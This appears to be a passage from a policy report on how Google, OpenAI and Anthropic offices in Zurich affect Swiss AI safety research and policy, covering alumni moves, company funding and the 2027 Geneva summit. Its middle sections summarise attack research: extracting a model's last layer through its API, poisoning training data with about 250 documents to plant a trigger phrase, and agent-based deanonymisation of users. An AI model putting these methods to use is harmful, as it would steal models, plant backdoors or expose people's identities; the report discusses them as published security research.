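| Group | People | Frontier AI company | Own start-up | Other company | University or research institute | Unknown |
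|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vechev, ETH | 19 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Tramèr, ETH | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flammarion, EPFL | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **All three** | **25** | **1** | **8** | **5** | **8** | **3** |
| LIONS, EPFL (for comparison) | 12 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

No doctoral graduate or postdoc from these groups is confirmed to have moved to a frontier company's Zurich office. The person from Tramèr's group who joined a frontier company, Rando, works on safety at Anthropic but doesn't say in which city. He may well not be in Zurich, since Anthropic advertises most of its safety jobs in London and the United States. The LIONS graduate who joined Google DeepMind could also be in Zurich or elsewhere.

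Rando still does safety research, but his work at Anthropic is not independent. He also still supervises students, who now come through Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, which pairs aspiring safety researchers with mentors. Debenedetti, also from Tramèr's group, became a research scientist at the AI Sequrity Company and still works on prompt injection.

None of the 22 people with known jobs works for a government institute that tests AI. Tramèr's and Flammarion's groups train the kind of people such an institute would want, and Britain has one that hires them. Without a similar employer, Switzerland would find it hard to keep these people in public service after their doctorates.

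The 19 alumni of Vechev's group are too few to show that the frontier companies have barely affected safety research. Even if one in seven graduates joined a frontier company, a list of 19 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The list also has three more specific problems.

First, the list is old. It gives one person's employer as Hitachi ABB Power Grids, which changed its name in 2021, and it includes people who left ETH long before ChatGPT was released. Anthropic could not have made them an offer because it did not exist yet. Only the few who left most recently could have gone straight from the group to one of the new Zurich offices.

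The list also includes many people who never worked on AI safety. Two founded NetFabric, a company for managing computer networks, and one works in blockchain security. Whether a network specialist joins Google does not affect the strength of safety research. Of the eight founders, only three started firms that SRI Lab describes as working on robust or safe AI.

Finally, the list is incomplete. It omits Marc Fischer and Luca Beurer-Kellner, both former doctoral students in the group, whom Invariant Labs named as its chief executive and chief technology officer. The group also lists 23 former interns without saying what they do now. Two of them, Guldimann and Spiridonov, are listed first on the COMPL-AI paper, and another later joined the core team that built Apertus 1.5. A frontier company could have hired several of the others, and the list would not show it.

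Five of the 19 went to universities or research institutes abroad, three in the United States, one in Israel and one in Bulgaria. On this list, foreign universities took more people from Switzerland than the frontier companies did. Researchers often have to move abroad to get a permanent post, so few people would call this a drain, but a professor in Illinois is no more available to advise the Swiss government on short notice than an engineer at OpenAI.

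The share is much higher in NZZ's count, where seven of twelve ETH AI Center graduates joined American technology companies, because the centre's graduates are much more recent than most of Vechev's and NZZ also counted companies that don't train frontier models. Vechev's group may also attract people who want to start companies, since it has started so many. Both known moves to frontier companies, Rando's and the LIONS graduate's, are recent, which is more worrying than the totals, but two people are too few to show a trend.

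### Have the groups grown or shrunk since the offices opened?

Tramèr's group seems to have grown slightly since December 2024. In 2026 he lists eight doctoral students, including Rando, and one postdoc. Six of the students had published with him by the end of 2024. A seventh first appears as a co-author in July 2025, and neither the eighth nor the postdoc is a co-author on his recent conference papers. If people publish soon after they arrive, two or three of the nine are new.

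This method is crude because students can write a paper with a professor before they join the group, and some join long before their first paper. The list also covers only current members, so anyone who left without announcing a new job would be missing. Rando and Debenedetti already work elsewhere, and once they finish their degrees the group will have six doctoral students unless Tramèr recruits more.

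Flammarion has five doctoral students, according to EPFL. Three others graduated in 2024 and one in 2026. Either he recruited some of the five after those departures, or the group was larger in 2023. No earlier public list shows which. The group could also do less safety research without shrinking, because its students work on theory as well, and Andriushchenko, its most prominent safety researcher, has left.

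Vechev's group is the hardest to judge. In the March 2026 copy, it listed seven master's students, interns and visiting students. Three of the 19 people on its alumni list still had research posts in the group, and one of those three also ran a start-up. The number of short projects changes with the semester, so seven could be normal or half the earlier number.

None of this suggests that the offices have emptied the university groups, which was unlikely within two years because someone who began a doctorate in 2023 will usually not look for a job until 2027. An office could affect a group much sooner by hiring people who would otherwise have applied for its next doctoral place, but those people would not appear on an alumni page.

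## What do the companies give Swiss safety research, and at what cost?

The companies that hire from ETH and EPFL also give the two universities money, mentors, internships and co-authors. The co-authors have probably helped safety research most, since one joint paper led OpenAI and Google to change their products. But the joint papers came from ties between individual researchers, and most of the papers would probably exist without the Zurich offices.

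### Google's gift to the ETH AI Center

Google gave the ETH AI Center 500,000 francs in 2026 and supported three ETH doctoral students with money and mentors, according to Netzwoche, citing NZZ. It is unclear whether this support was part of the 500,000 francs, or what the students work on.

At the centre's rates, a doctoral fellow earns roughly 234,000 francs in three years, so the gift would pay for about two fellows. That is a real help to a programme that offered five to eight places in 2025. But donors gave ETH as a whole more than 685 million francs that year, partly because of an exceptional donation from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation (ETH Foundation, 2026), and Google's gift is less than a thousandth of that. Google therefore has little financial leverage over ETH, though it may have more over the centre.

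Most of the money probably doesn't go to safety research. *Sie forschen rund um KI* (ETH Foundation, 2021) profiles researchers who were designing drugs, forecasting heat waves and improving construction robots, among other things. Safety was one of the twelve areas open to the centre's 2025 fellows, and a twelfth of Google's gift would pay one fellow for about half a year.

Universities also don't seem to need a Google office nearby to get the company's money. INSAIT, Martin Vechev's institute in Sofia, received three million dollars from Google in 2022 for computing and scholarships, according to the company's *New support for AI advancement in Central and Eastern Europe*. A later round included another million for eight doctoral scholarships, and Google researchers help to mentor the students. Google may have given ETH more than the 2026 gift, but the known sums for INSAIT are larger.

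A donor can affect what people study without attaching any conditions. The gift to the centre probably has the least influence, since the fellows and their professors still choose the topics. Giving a particular student money and a mentor is likely to matter more, because the mentor has views about which problems merit three years of work and may later recommend the student for a job. For a student who studies jailbreaks, a mentor who has seen how Gemini fails in practice could be more useful than the money. But the same student might hesitate to write a thesis showing that Gemini fails more often than its competitors.

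Despite the gift, Andreas Krause, the centre's head, has publicly worried about how many of its graduates join such companies. But raising that concern is easier than publishing evidence that a donor's product is dangerous, and the centre does not seem to have had to decide publicly whether to do so.

### Does company money change research?

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known study of the subject, searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants and awards from large technology companies. Of the 149 whose funding it could establish, 77 (52 percent) had received such money at some point. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58 percent) had. That number rose to 32 when the study also counted funding during a doctorate and earlier jobs at these companies, including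 internships.

In the same data, 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding had received company money. That is 58 percent, the same share as among the ethics researchers, so the companies did not obviously single out their potential critics. The overall share is uncertain, because 118 professors published too little about their funding to tell whether they had taken company money. If none of them had, the share among all 267 would be 29 percent.

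More importantly, Abdalla and Abdalla measured who received money, not whether the money changed what they wrote. To argue that it has an effect, they compare the technology industry with the tobacco industry, which funded research into other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Historians know the motive because lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release their documents. Abdalla and Abdalla have no such documents for most of the technology industry, and acknowledge that they cannot prove intent and that the analogy is imperfect.

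Academics who read early versions of Abdalla and Abdalla's paper replied that peer review protects research from its funders. The pair answered that medicine had peer review too, and the tobacco industry still influenced its research. This is a good answer about the choice of topics, because a reviewer can spot a mistake in a paper on jailbreaks but can't review a paper that a researcher decided not to write.

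Citations are another way to look for influence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and uses their acknowledgements to identify company funding. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none.

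This could mean that company funding brings attention, or that companies pick researchers who were already doing well. Gnewuch and Ruas also found that company-funded papers cite each other more than other papers cite them, but only by about 2 percent. Their data end before the boom that followed ChatGPT and leave out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. They did not separate safety research from other AI research, and neither study looked at Switzerland on its own.

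Interviews can reveal pressures that don't appear in a paper's acknowledgements. *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (Berman, Williams and Cohen, 2024) draws on interviews with 90 academics about how they use and resist company interests. One said that the "enormous amount of money" has a "gravitational influence for universities", and that all of them now have an AI institute and an AI ethics institute. This is one academic's impression, and it cannot show how often the money changed anyone's research plans.

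Company funding may subtly influence which topics researchers study. *When There's no Fun in Funding*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, describes how outside money can push ethicists towards teaching society to live with a technology and away from asking whether the technology is desirable at all. The equivalent in safety research would be a company that pays for work on making its model harder to jailbreak but never for work on whether to release it.

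Florian Tramèr's and Nicolas Flammarion's groups study attacks and defences, the kind of safety research that companies would be happy to fund. But company money is a weak explanation for their choice of topic, at least in Tramèr's case, since most of his funders are foundations and charities. He also trained in computer security, and would probably study attacks whoever funded him.

### How ETH, Google and OpenAI researchers extracted part of a model

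Companies sell access to their models through an API, which lets other programs send text and receive answers, but they keep the models themselves secret. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an ordinary customer could work out part of what was inside such a model. Nine of the fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI and two at ETH (Daniel Paleka and Tramèr).

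The method relies on how language models choose the next token (a word or part of a word). A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but the model's last layer calculates all the scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. If that list has 1,024 entries, every set of scores is a combination of the same 1,024 basic patterns. In mathematical terms, a table of the model's outputs has a rank of at most 1,024, however many outputs it contains.

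Someone who collects enough outputs can therefore count the patterns to learn the model's width, which is the length of the internal list. The width often indicates how large the whole model is. A further calculation recovers the last layer, except for a transformation that cannot be determined from the outputs.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than 20 dollars. They found widths of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had not previously confirmed. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost 200 and 800 dollars. They estimated that extracting the last layers of these versions would cost 2,000 and 8,000 dollars, but did not do so, to keep the models secure. OpenAI confirmed that all the widths were correct.

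Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that knowing one layer has no immediate practical use. They wanted to show that theft through the API is possible for the largest commercial models, from which nobody had previously extracted precise information. This matters for safety because someone who stole a whole model could run it without the company's safeguards, though the researchers saw no obvious way to get beyond the last layer.

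Carlini and colleagues warned every service they knew to be vulnerable. In response, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, an effect few university papers on AI safety have had.

It is harder to say how much the university researchers needed the companies. Another team, Finlayson and colleagues, discovered the same weakness at about the same time, so it would probably have become public anyway. OpenAI let the researchers attack its models and confirmed that their answers were right. An outsider might have published the same widths with less certainty and some legal risk.

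In return, OpenAI had a say in what they tested and published. They chose the five models because those were the only commercial ones for which they could get advance permission. None was Google's, although most of the authors worked there. OpenAI also asked them not to publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they agreed. There was a reasonable security argument for this, since the model was still in use while ada and babbage were not. But two researchers at a Swiss public university had still learned a fact about a widely used product and agreed to keep it from the public. Withholding a model's width hardly matters, but withholding evidence that a model helped people make weapons would matter a great deal.

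### Two joint papers that depended less on the companies

ETH is also listed on a large study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the text that a model learns from. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1 percent, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many poisoned documents it takes to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appears. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much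 clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the text.

The researchers chose gibberish, a harmless result, because they could measure it during training. They found the same pattern when they poisoned the later training of existing models to make them answer harmful requests. The pattern may not hold for today's frontier models, which presumably have far more than 13 billion parameters.

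It would be generous to call this a Swiss success, because only one of the thirteen researchers, Javier Rando, was from ETH, and he also listed Anthropic as his employer. The others came from the British government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and Oxford.

Switzerland could probably have done the experiment itself. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of text. If each chip manages about 400 trillion calculations a second, the 72 models needed roughly 175,000 GPU hours. That is far too much for most university groups, but it is less than two percent of the Swiss AI Initiative's first grant of 10 million hours. Even if the true figure were three times as high, the Alps supercomputer would have had enough capacity. The Apertus team also knows how to train models of this size.

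ETH had a much larger part in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., February 2026), a privacy study on whether language models can identify the people behind anonymous accounts. Four of the six authors were at ETH, which directed the research and ran the main experiments. Nicholas Carlini, by then at Anthropic, advised them.

The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67 percent, named the wrong person in 25 cases, and gave up on nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars, for work that might have taken a human investigator hours.

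The researchers point out that people who publish their LinkedIn profile are easier to find than people who are trying to hide, so the success rate for truly anonymous accounts is probably lower. For a more realistic test, they used partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agent examined 33 scientists who had talked about their past research and named 11 of them. The researchers judged nine of the names correct but could not confirm them with certainty.

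This result is unflattering to Anthropic, and an Anthropic employee helped publish it. That is some evidence that company co-authors do not suppress bad news, but it is not strong, because an earlier study by Li had already identified six scientists from the same interviews, so Anthropic had little left to hide. ETH's ethics board approved the study by Lermen and colleagues, who published neither the names nor the code.

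The researchers used only models that anyone can pay for, so they needed no favours from a company. This may be one reason why ETH could direct the work. But they don't report that any company changed its products in response, and they doubt that the companies could stop such searches, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or ranking.

Carlini co-authored all three papers, first at Google DeepMind and then at Anthropic, so the collaboration with ETH seems to have followed him. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* appeared in March 2024, nine months before OpenAI and Anthropic came to Zurich. It lists its authors' employers but not their cities, so Google's Zurich staff may have contributed. Tramèr's year at Google in Zurich may also have strengthened the collaboration. Still, the papers are much better evidence that Switzerland benefits from contact with the companies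 than that it benefits from their Zurich offices.

### Which joint papers count as independent?

One way to handle company ties is to label them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments, puts an asterisk next to every reference that was published by a for-profit AI company or has more than half its authors working for one. Flammarion's former student Maksym Andriushchenko is among the report's writers. The table applies the more-than-half rule to the three papers.

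| Paper | Authors at AI companies | Authors at ETH | Asterisk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, model stealing | 10 of 14 | 2 | Yes |
| Souly and colleagues, data poisoning | 3 of 13 | 1, also at Anthropic | No |
| Lermen and colleagues, deanonymisation | 1 of 6 | 4 | No |

The rule gives sensible results for the model-stealing paper, where OpenAI influenced what the researchers published, and for the deanonymisation study, which ETH directed. The poisoning study is harder to classify because company staff were a minority but included one of the main contributors.

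The rule would miss gifts. A paper by three ETH doctoral students whom Google pays and mentors would have no asterisk, although Google might have influenced it more than Carlini influenced the deanonymisation study. Readers would learn about the money only if the students mentioned it in their acknowledgements.

Abdalla and Abdalla consider such labels inadequate and want universities to cut or severely reduce their financial ties with the companies. This would greatly hinder safety research because, as they admit, critical work on secret systems is nearly impossible without the owners' help. They propose a law forcing companies to let unaffiliated academics examine their systems. Switzerland has no such law, so an ETH researcher who wants to look inside Gemini or Claude has to ask Google or Anthropic for permission or take a job there.

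### Internships and second jobs

Internships let ETH researchers use models and computing power that no university has, then bring that experience back to the lab. Javier Abad, for example, worked at Google DeepMind during his doctorate.

The company usually chooses the project and has to approve the publication, and its review can cover more than trade secrets. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams about research on certain subjects. The documents are several years old, and Google may have changed its rules since. But an intern from ETH has less power to resist such a request than a senior scientist, and may be hoping for a permanent job.

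Professors can also work for a company and a university at once, as Marc Pollefeys does at Microsoft and ETH. This may help ETH keep professors whose market salary it cannot pay, and their students get to know an industrial laboratory. Microsoft also has a joint research programme with ETH and EPFL, in which professors and Microsoft researchers propose projects together, so a professor who applies needs a partner at Microsoft who likes the topic.

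When someone has a dual affiliation, it can be hard to tell which role they are speaking in. Pollefeys defended the Swiss approach to AI regulation and warned in his interview with Swissinfo that export controls on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, could cost companies large contracts. Both opinions would suit Microsoft. Swissinfo gave both of his job titles, so readers could take that into account, but a member of parliament who heard the same opinions from "a professor at ETH" would not know to do so.

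Pollefeys works on computer vision, so his case is weak evidence about safety research. The conflict would be greater for a professor of AI safety who also worked at Anthropic. She might know about a dangerous ability of Claude that the company had not announced, and her contract might forbid her to mention it when the federal government asked for advice. None of the leaders of the main safety groups at ETH and EPFL is known to hold such a post today. Rando comes closest, as a doctoral student who already works at Anthropic.

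The federal rules for professors at ETH and EPFL allow outside work as long as it doesn't interfere with their university duties. This mainly protects their time for university work. Whether a professor may publish something that harms the company they also work for depends on their contract with it, which is rarely public. The Swiss constitution guarantees freedom of research, which should protect a professor if a donor asks ETH to stop a project, but it doesn't oblige the donor to give again the following year.

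### Jared Kaplan's lecture

Some exchanges involve no money or contract. ETH Zurich's *Global Lecture Series* (2026) announced that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, would speak at the university on 10 December 2026 with Ana Klimovic, an associate professor of computer science. The hour-long event would include audience questions and cover topics such as AI safety, the role of universities in frontier research, how researchers should choose their questions and how to train the next generation of students.

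Kaplan is a good person to ask, because companies like his have made these questions urgent. His early research showed how models improve with more computing power and data, which is largely why universities can no longer build the best ones. Students who want to work on safety can also hear from someone who decides what Anthropic studies.

The lecture also gives Anthropic free advertising among people it would like to hire, while it is recruiting in Zurich. ETH's announcement introduces the company as "an AI lab whose research and products put safety at the frontier", which closely follows Anthropic's own slogan. This is minor, and universities often copy a speaker's biography without much thought, but ETH should describe these companies in its own words if it wants to be a source of independent judgement about them.

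How much Swiss safety research gains from the hour depends on the questions people ask. For example, someone from Tramèr's group could ask why Anthropic advertises its alignment jobs in San Francisco and London but not in Zurich.

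## Do the offices help or weaken Swiss policy capacity on AI?

The companies have probably hired few people away from the Swiss federal government so far, because it employs few people they would want. Switzerland has no public institute that tests frontier models, and the federal bodies that deal with AI mostly do legal or administrative work. Competition with Google and Anthropic for staff would matter much more if the government set up a testing institute, as some members of parliament want.

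### Who works on AI in the federal government

The federal government spreads responsibility for AI across many bodies. The table draws on two overviews, the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* and its companion page *Artificial intelligence*. They describe tasks but not staff numbers or professions, so the last column is a guess based on the tasks.

| Federal body | Task | Expertise it mainly needs |
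|---|---|---|
| Federal Office of Justice | Drafting the AI bill | Law |
| Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) | Measures that are not legally binding, such as voluntary commitments by industries | Media and telecoms regulation |
| Directorate of International Law | International AI rules | Law |
| Data protection commissioner | Monitoring compliance with the Data Protection Act | Law and IT |
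| Institute of Intellectual Property | Effects on copyright and patents | Law |
| Federal Chancellery | Strategy for the administration's own use of AI, central contact point | IT management |
| Data Science Competence Center | Data science services for other offices | Data science |

Only the Data Science Competence Center at the Federal Statistical Office clearly needs people who can build AI systems. Even a good data scientist there may never have tested whether a frontier model will help with a cyberattack. The Federal Office for Cybersecurity appears in neither overview, which suggests that it has no formal role in regulating AI, but it probably still sees AI-assisted attacks in its daily work.

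The AI bill will create some demand for staff. It will implement the Council of Europe's AI convention, which Switzerland signed in March 2025, and cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. The justice department has until the end of 2026 to prepare a draft for consultation, when cantons, parties and associations comment before parliament gets the bill. Lawyers can write the draft, but supervision will also need people who can test, for example, whether a bank's lending model treats applicants fairly. That skill is much more common than the ability to test Claude or Gemini for dangerous capabilities. The authorities also have plenty of time to hire, since Swiss legislation usually takes several years.

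Money seems to be a more immediate limit on policy capacity than recruitment by the companies. In February 2026 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, said it could not advance several digital projects as fast as it wanted. PCtipp's *Bundesverwaltung priorisiert KI-Strategiemassnahmen* reports that the Chancellery now has two million francs a year for measures supporting the administration's AI strategy. The Chancellery kept six of its eight planned measures and dropped an AI handbook.

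The federal government has 116 AI projects, such as forecasting pollen levels and finding solar panels in aerial photographs. Officials may learn a good deal about using AI from them, but very little about loss of control. The government had planned to examine a larger federal AI coordination office in 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council announced priorities for 2026*. The Chancellery took over the central contact point for AI in February 2026, and the idea may not have gone any further.

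### Who could test a frontier model?

Germany decided in June 2026 to set up an AI safety and security institute, which started work in Berlin at the end of August. For now it consists mainly of two existing authorities, according to finanzen.at's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). The Federal Office for Information Security handles attacks and misuse, while the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, handles unintended errors, such as a medical AI overlooking a tumour.

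Switzerland could start in the same way with its closest equivalents, the Federal Office for Cybersecurity and OFCOM. It could open such an institute without outbidding Google for staff, but it might have to outbid Google to make the institute good at testing frontier models. The German IT industry association Bitkom wants Germany's new institute to pay salaries outside the public scales so that it can deal with Anthropic and OpenAI as an equal, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) links pay and flexibility to the case for making the institute a GmbH, a limited company. The state can own such a company without employing its staff as civil servants.

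A testing institute also needs access to the models. Bitkom cites the British AI Security Institute as an example for Germany. It tested Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before their release. The EU was having more trouble getting access when Germany made its decision. The Decoder noted a report that the EU's cybersecurity agency would receive Mythos, but said there was no official word of successful cooperation with either company. Both companies have offices in the EU, so offices in Zurich are unlikely to be enough to get Swiss testers access.

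In his column in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* series, Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council, parliament's larger chamber, suggested that the existing National Test Institute for Cybersecurity (NTC) become an independent testing centre for AI. He pointed out that AI companies largely test their own models. He wants the NTC to follow the example of the Spiez Laboratory, which does this kind of work for chemical and biological hazards. The NTC has experience with ordinary digital security but would have to add expertise in AI models.

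Most of the Swiss expertise the NTC would need is at the universities. The Swiss National AI Institute can draw on more than 70 AI professorships, according to PCtipp, though few of them focus on safety. Florian Tramèr's and Martin Vechev's groups at ETH have already built tests that a public institute could use, including AgentDojo for prompt injection and COMPL-AI for the EU's AI Act. But a professor can't easily ask a doctoral student to repeat the same tests on every new version of Gemini, because repeat results would be hard to publish. A regulator would need those repeated tests, so it would have to employ its own testers or pay a university to run them.

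### Do the government and the companies want the same people?

Federal pay is far below the salaries Anthropic advertised in Zurich. Even a member of the Federal Council earns a little under half a million francs a year, while Anthropic's range went up to 680,000.

This comparison is misleading for most people who make AI policy. Someone at the Federal Office of Justice who drafts transparency rules could not do Anthropic's pre-training job. The companies' known research vacancies in Zurich are for people who train, test or protect models. A lawyer who understands AI is more likely to get an offer from a Swiss bank or law firm. The main exception is OpenAI's job helping governments adopt its products. That job could be based in Zurich and would suit someone who knows how ministries work.

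For testing, however, the NTC would want people who can hijack an AI agent, and Google has advertised in Zurich for a red team that does this. Twenty such people at Anthropic's lowest advertised Zurich salary of 280,000 francs would cost 5.6 million francs a year, before social insurance and computing. At half that salary they would cost 2.8 million, still more than the Chancellery has for its AI strategy measures. Twenty is an illustrative number, but a much smaller team would struggle to test several companies' models at once.

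The government might not have to match company pay. Some graduates would accept less for public-interest work, especially if they could examine models from every company and warn officials about them. Britain has shown that a public institute can recruit such people.

The policy organisations outside government also mostly need people the Zurich offices are not looking for. ICT4Peace works on technology and peace policy, while AlgorithmWatch and Digitale Gesellschaft campaign on digital rights. They often make legal arguments to the government, so someone who knows administrative procedure may be more useful to them than someone who can make image generation faster. If one of them wanted its own technical expert on frontier models, it would face the same pay gap as a public institute.

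### How companies take part in Swiss politics

A planned Swiss law on large platforms and search engines could impose new duties and large fines on Google. *Keiner will Röstis neues Gesetz* (Marjanović, 2026) describes a draft that would require such services to explain how they rank recommendations and why they delete posts. It would cover services that at least a tenth of the population uses every month, and OFCOM estimates that five to fifteen companies would qualify. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, which is more than 20 billion dollars for Google's parent company.

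The consultation on that draft closed in February 2026. AlgorithmWatch, Digitale Gesellschaft and a consumer protection group called the draft toothless and asked the government to include generative AI systems such as ChatGPT. If they succeed, the change could also hurt OpenAI's interests. The companies' views on the separate AI bill should become easier to check, because the government publishes consultation responses.

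Some company views are already public. Urs Hölzle, who helped bring Google to Zurich, said on an EPFL podcast that the EU was thinking "99% about the problems and risks and zero about the opportunities", according to Swissinfo. A podcast from a federal university gives a company's senior engineer a respectable platform. EPFL could invite a critic of the companies to the next episode.

Influence through industry associations is harder to trace, because an association's position combines those of many members. About 200 people from politics, business and science attended a forum by the association Digitalswitzerland in Bern on 15 September 2026. The association presented an update of its 23-measure AI action plan and a campaign with the Swiss public broadcaster to teach more than a million people about AI in 2027, according to *Digitalswitzerland*, an article on the media news site persoenlich.com.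 Albert Rösti, the federal councillor in charge of communications and the summit, warned there that a very strict law covering everything could hinder innovation. He had argued for minimal regulation before, so the forum is evidence of shared views more than of persuasion.

Members of parliament have also founded a group on AI, which includes nearly 30 of the 246 members. Its backers are the American software company Salesforce and swissAI, an association of AI users. PCtipp's *Neue parlamentarische Gruppe nimmt KI in den Fokus* reports that the backers have no vote but will supply expertise, topics and practical examples, while a consulting agency, Farner, runs the secretariat. Supplying the examples could matter more than voting, because politicians may usefully learn how AI helps a sales department but never hear about prompt injection unless somebody puts it on the programme. Google,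 OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are not among the first backers, although the group is open to more companies.

Companies also advise ministers more directly at meetings of the Digital Switzerland advisory board, alongside researchers, officials and civil society. At one meeting, Rösti and the participants discussed how the media and energy industries might regulate their own use of AI, according to PCtipp's *Schweizer Massnahmen zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats*. Advice from these industries is relevant to the bill, but because they mostly use AI that others develop, it cannot replace knowledge of how frontier models work.

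People who leave a company for a public job can bring expertise with them. Tramèr went from Google Brain in Zurich to ETH, though he had been a visiting academic at Google, not a typical employee. Anthropic's Zurich team is too new to have produced many such moves, but Google has been in the city much longer and is more likely to have former employees in public service. An official with this background could ask a company much better questions about its safety tests, but might also share the company's view of which risks matter.

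### Preparing the 2027 summit

Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, following summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India. The environment, transport, energy and communications department leads the preparations, working with the foreign affairs department and the department for economic affairs, education and research, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Federal Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate. She will help set the summit's themes and bring in high-level participants. Her appointment draws on Geneva's experience with international science rather than on the companies in Zurich.

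The government expects the summit to cost about six million francs, three times the Chancellery's annual budget for AI strategy measures. It is skipping a leaders' meeting to limit costs and wants private funding, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. Sponsors are not allowed to influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results. The rule is sensible, but companies will also take part in parallel events on the benefits of AI, where they can present their views without being sponsors.

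Rösti's aims already suit the companies quite well. He wants above all to highlight Switzerland's appeal to AI companies, and secondly to advance international cooperation (cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz*). In July he said he would regret it if risks dominated the end of the summit, and proposed that the industry certify companies for good practice (cash.ch's *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*). He also assigned the summit's innovation theme mainly to Swiss business and research, and trust to the state (Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel*, 2026).

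The Zurich offices give Rösti a success to point to, but he would probably favour light regulation even without them. His position also differed from that of the heads of several global technology companies, who, in the days before the September forum, had called for a slowdown so that people could better understand the threats from AI.

In October 2026, members of all six parliamentary groups asked for more resources and a summit that produces verifiable results, according to Watson's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. Their motions would have Switzerland work for international minimum standards on the extreme risks of the most capable models, support a network for independent testing, and strengthen Swiss projects for technical infrastructure. On 19 November, the Federal Council agreed to accept the motions without giving reasons, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung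 nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. The National Council votes next.

The Federal Council had been more cautious about another proposal a few days earlier. Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories wanted it to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty on severe AI risks. It shared some of their concerns but rejected the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). The Federal Council therefore seems willing to promote common standards and testing, but not to lead treaty negotiations.

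Switzerland may need outside technical advisers for international talks on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Britain and Germany can send people from their own institutes, but Swiss diplomats would have to ask a university or a company. Tramèr's group could tell them whether a proposed test is easy to cheat. A Gemini Safety researcher at Google's Zurich office might know more about how the test works on a current model, but would be advising on rules for their own employer.

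Respondents to a consultation for ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) repeatedly asked for transparency about how the organisers set the agenda, choose participants and use suggestions. For technical advice, it would help if the organisers published each adviser's name and employers, including any second employer of a professor.

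## How can one tell a drain from a gain?

Whether the offices weaken or strengthen independent safety research depends mostly on what their hires would otherwise be doing. Critics tend to assume they would be at ETH or EPFL, while supporters tend to assume they would be in California. Both are probably right about some of them, so it matters how many people are in each group.

### Three views of the offices

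Andreas Krause, head of the ETH AI Center, and NZZ think the companies take people whom Swiss public research needs. This argument is strongest when it concerns independence rather than headcount. Sanders and Schneier (2026) say in a Nature commentary, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, that universities are already losing out. In the full text on Schneier's blog, *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, they argue that the outflow threatens both curiosity-driven research and the independent criticism that universities provide. For example, if ETH loses its only expert on attacking a certain kind of AI agent, a regulator who wants an opinion from outside Google is no better off if Google hires twenty more testers.

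The strongest objection is that many of these people would have left anyway, since Google had been hiring in Zurich for two decades before OpenAI and Anthropic arrived. ETH can also replace those who leave. If a professor has five good applicants and money for one doctoral place, and the best applicant joins a company, the professor loses the difference between the best and the second best, which may be small.

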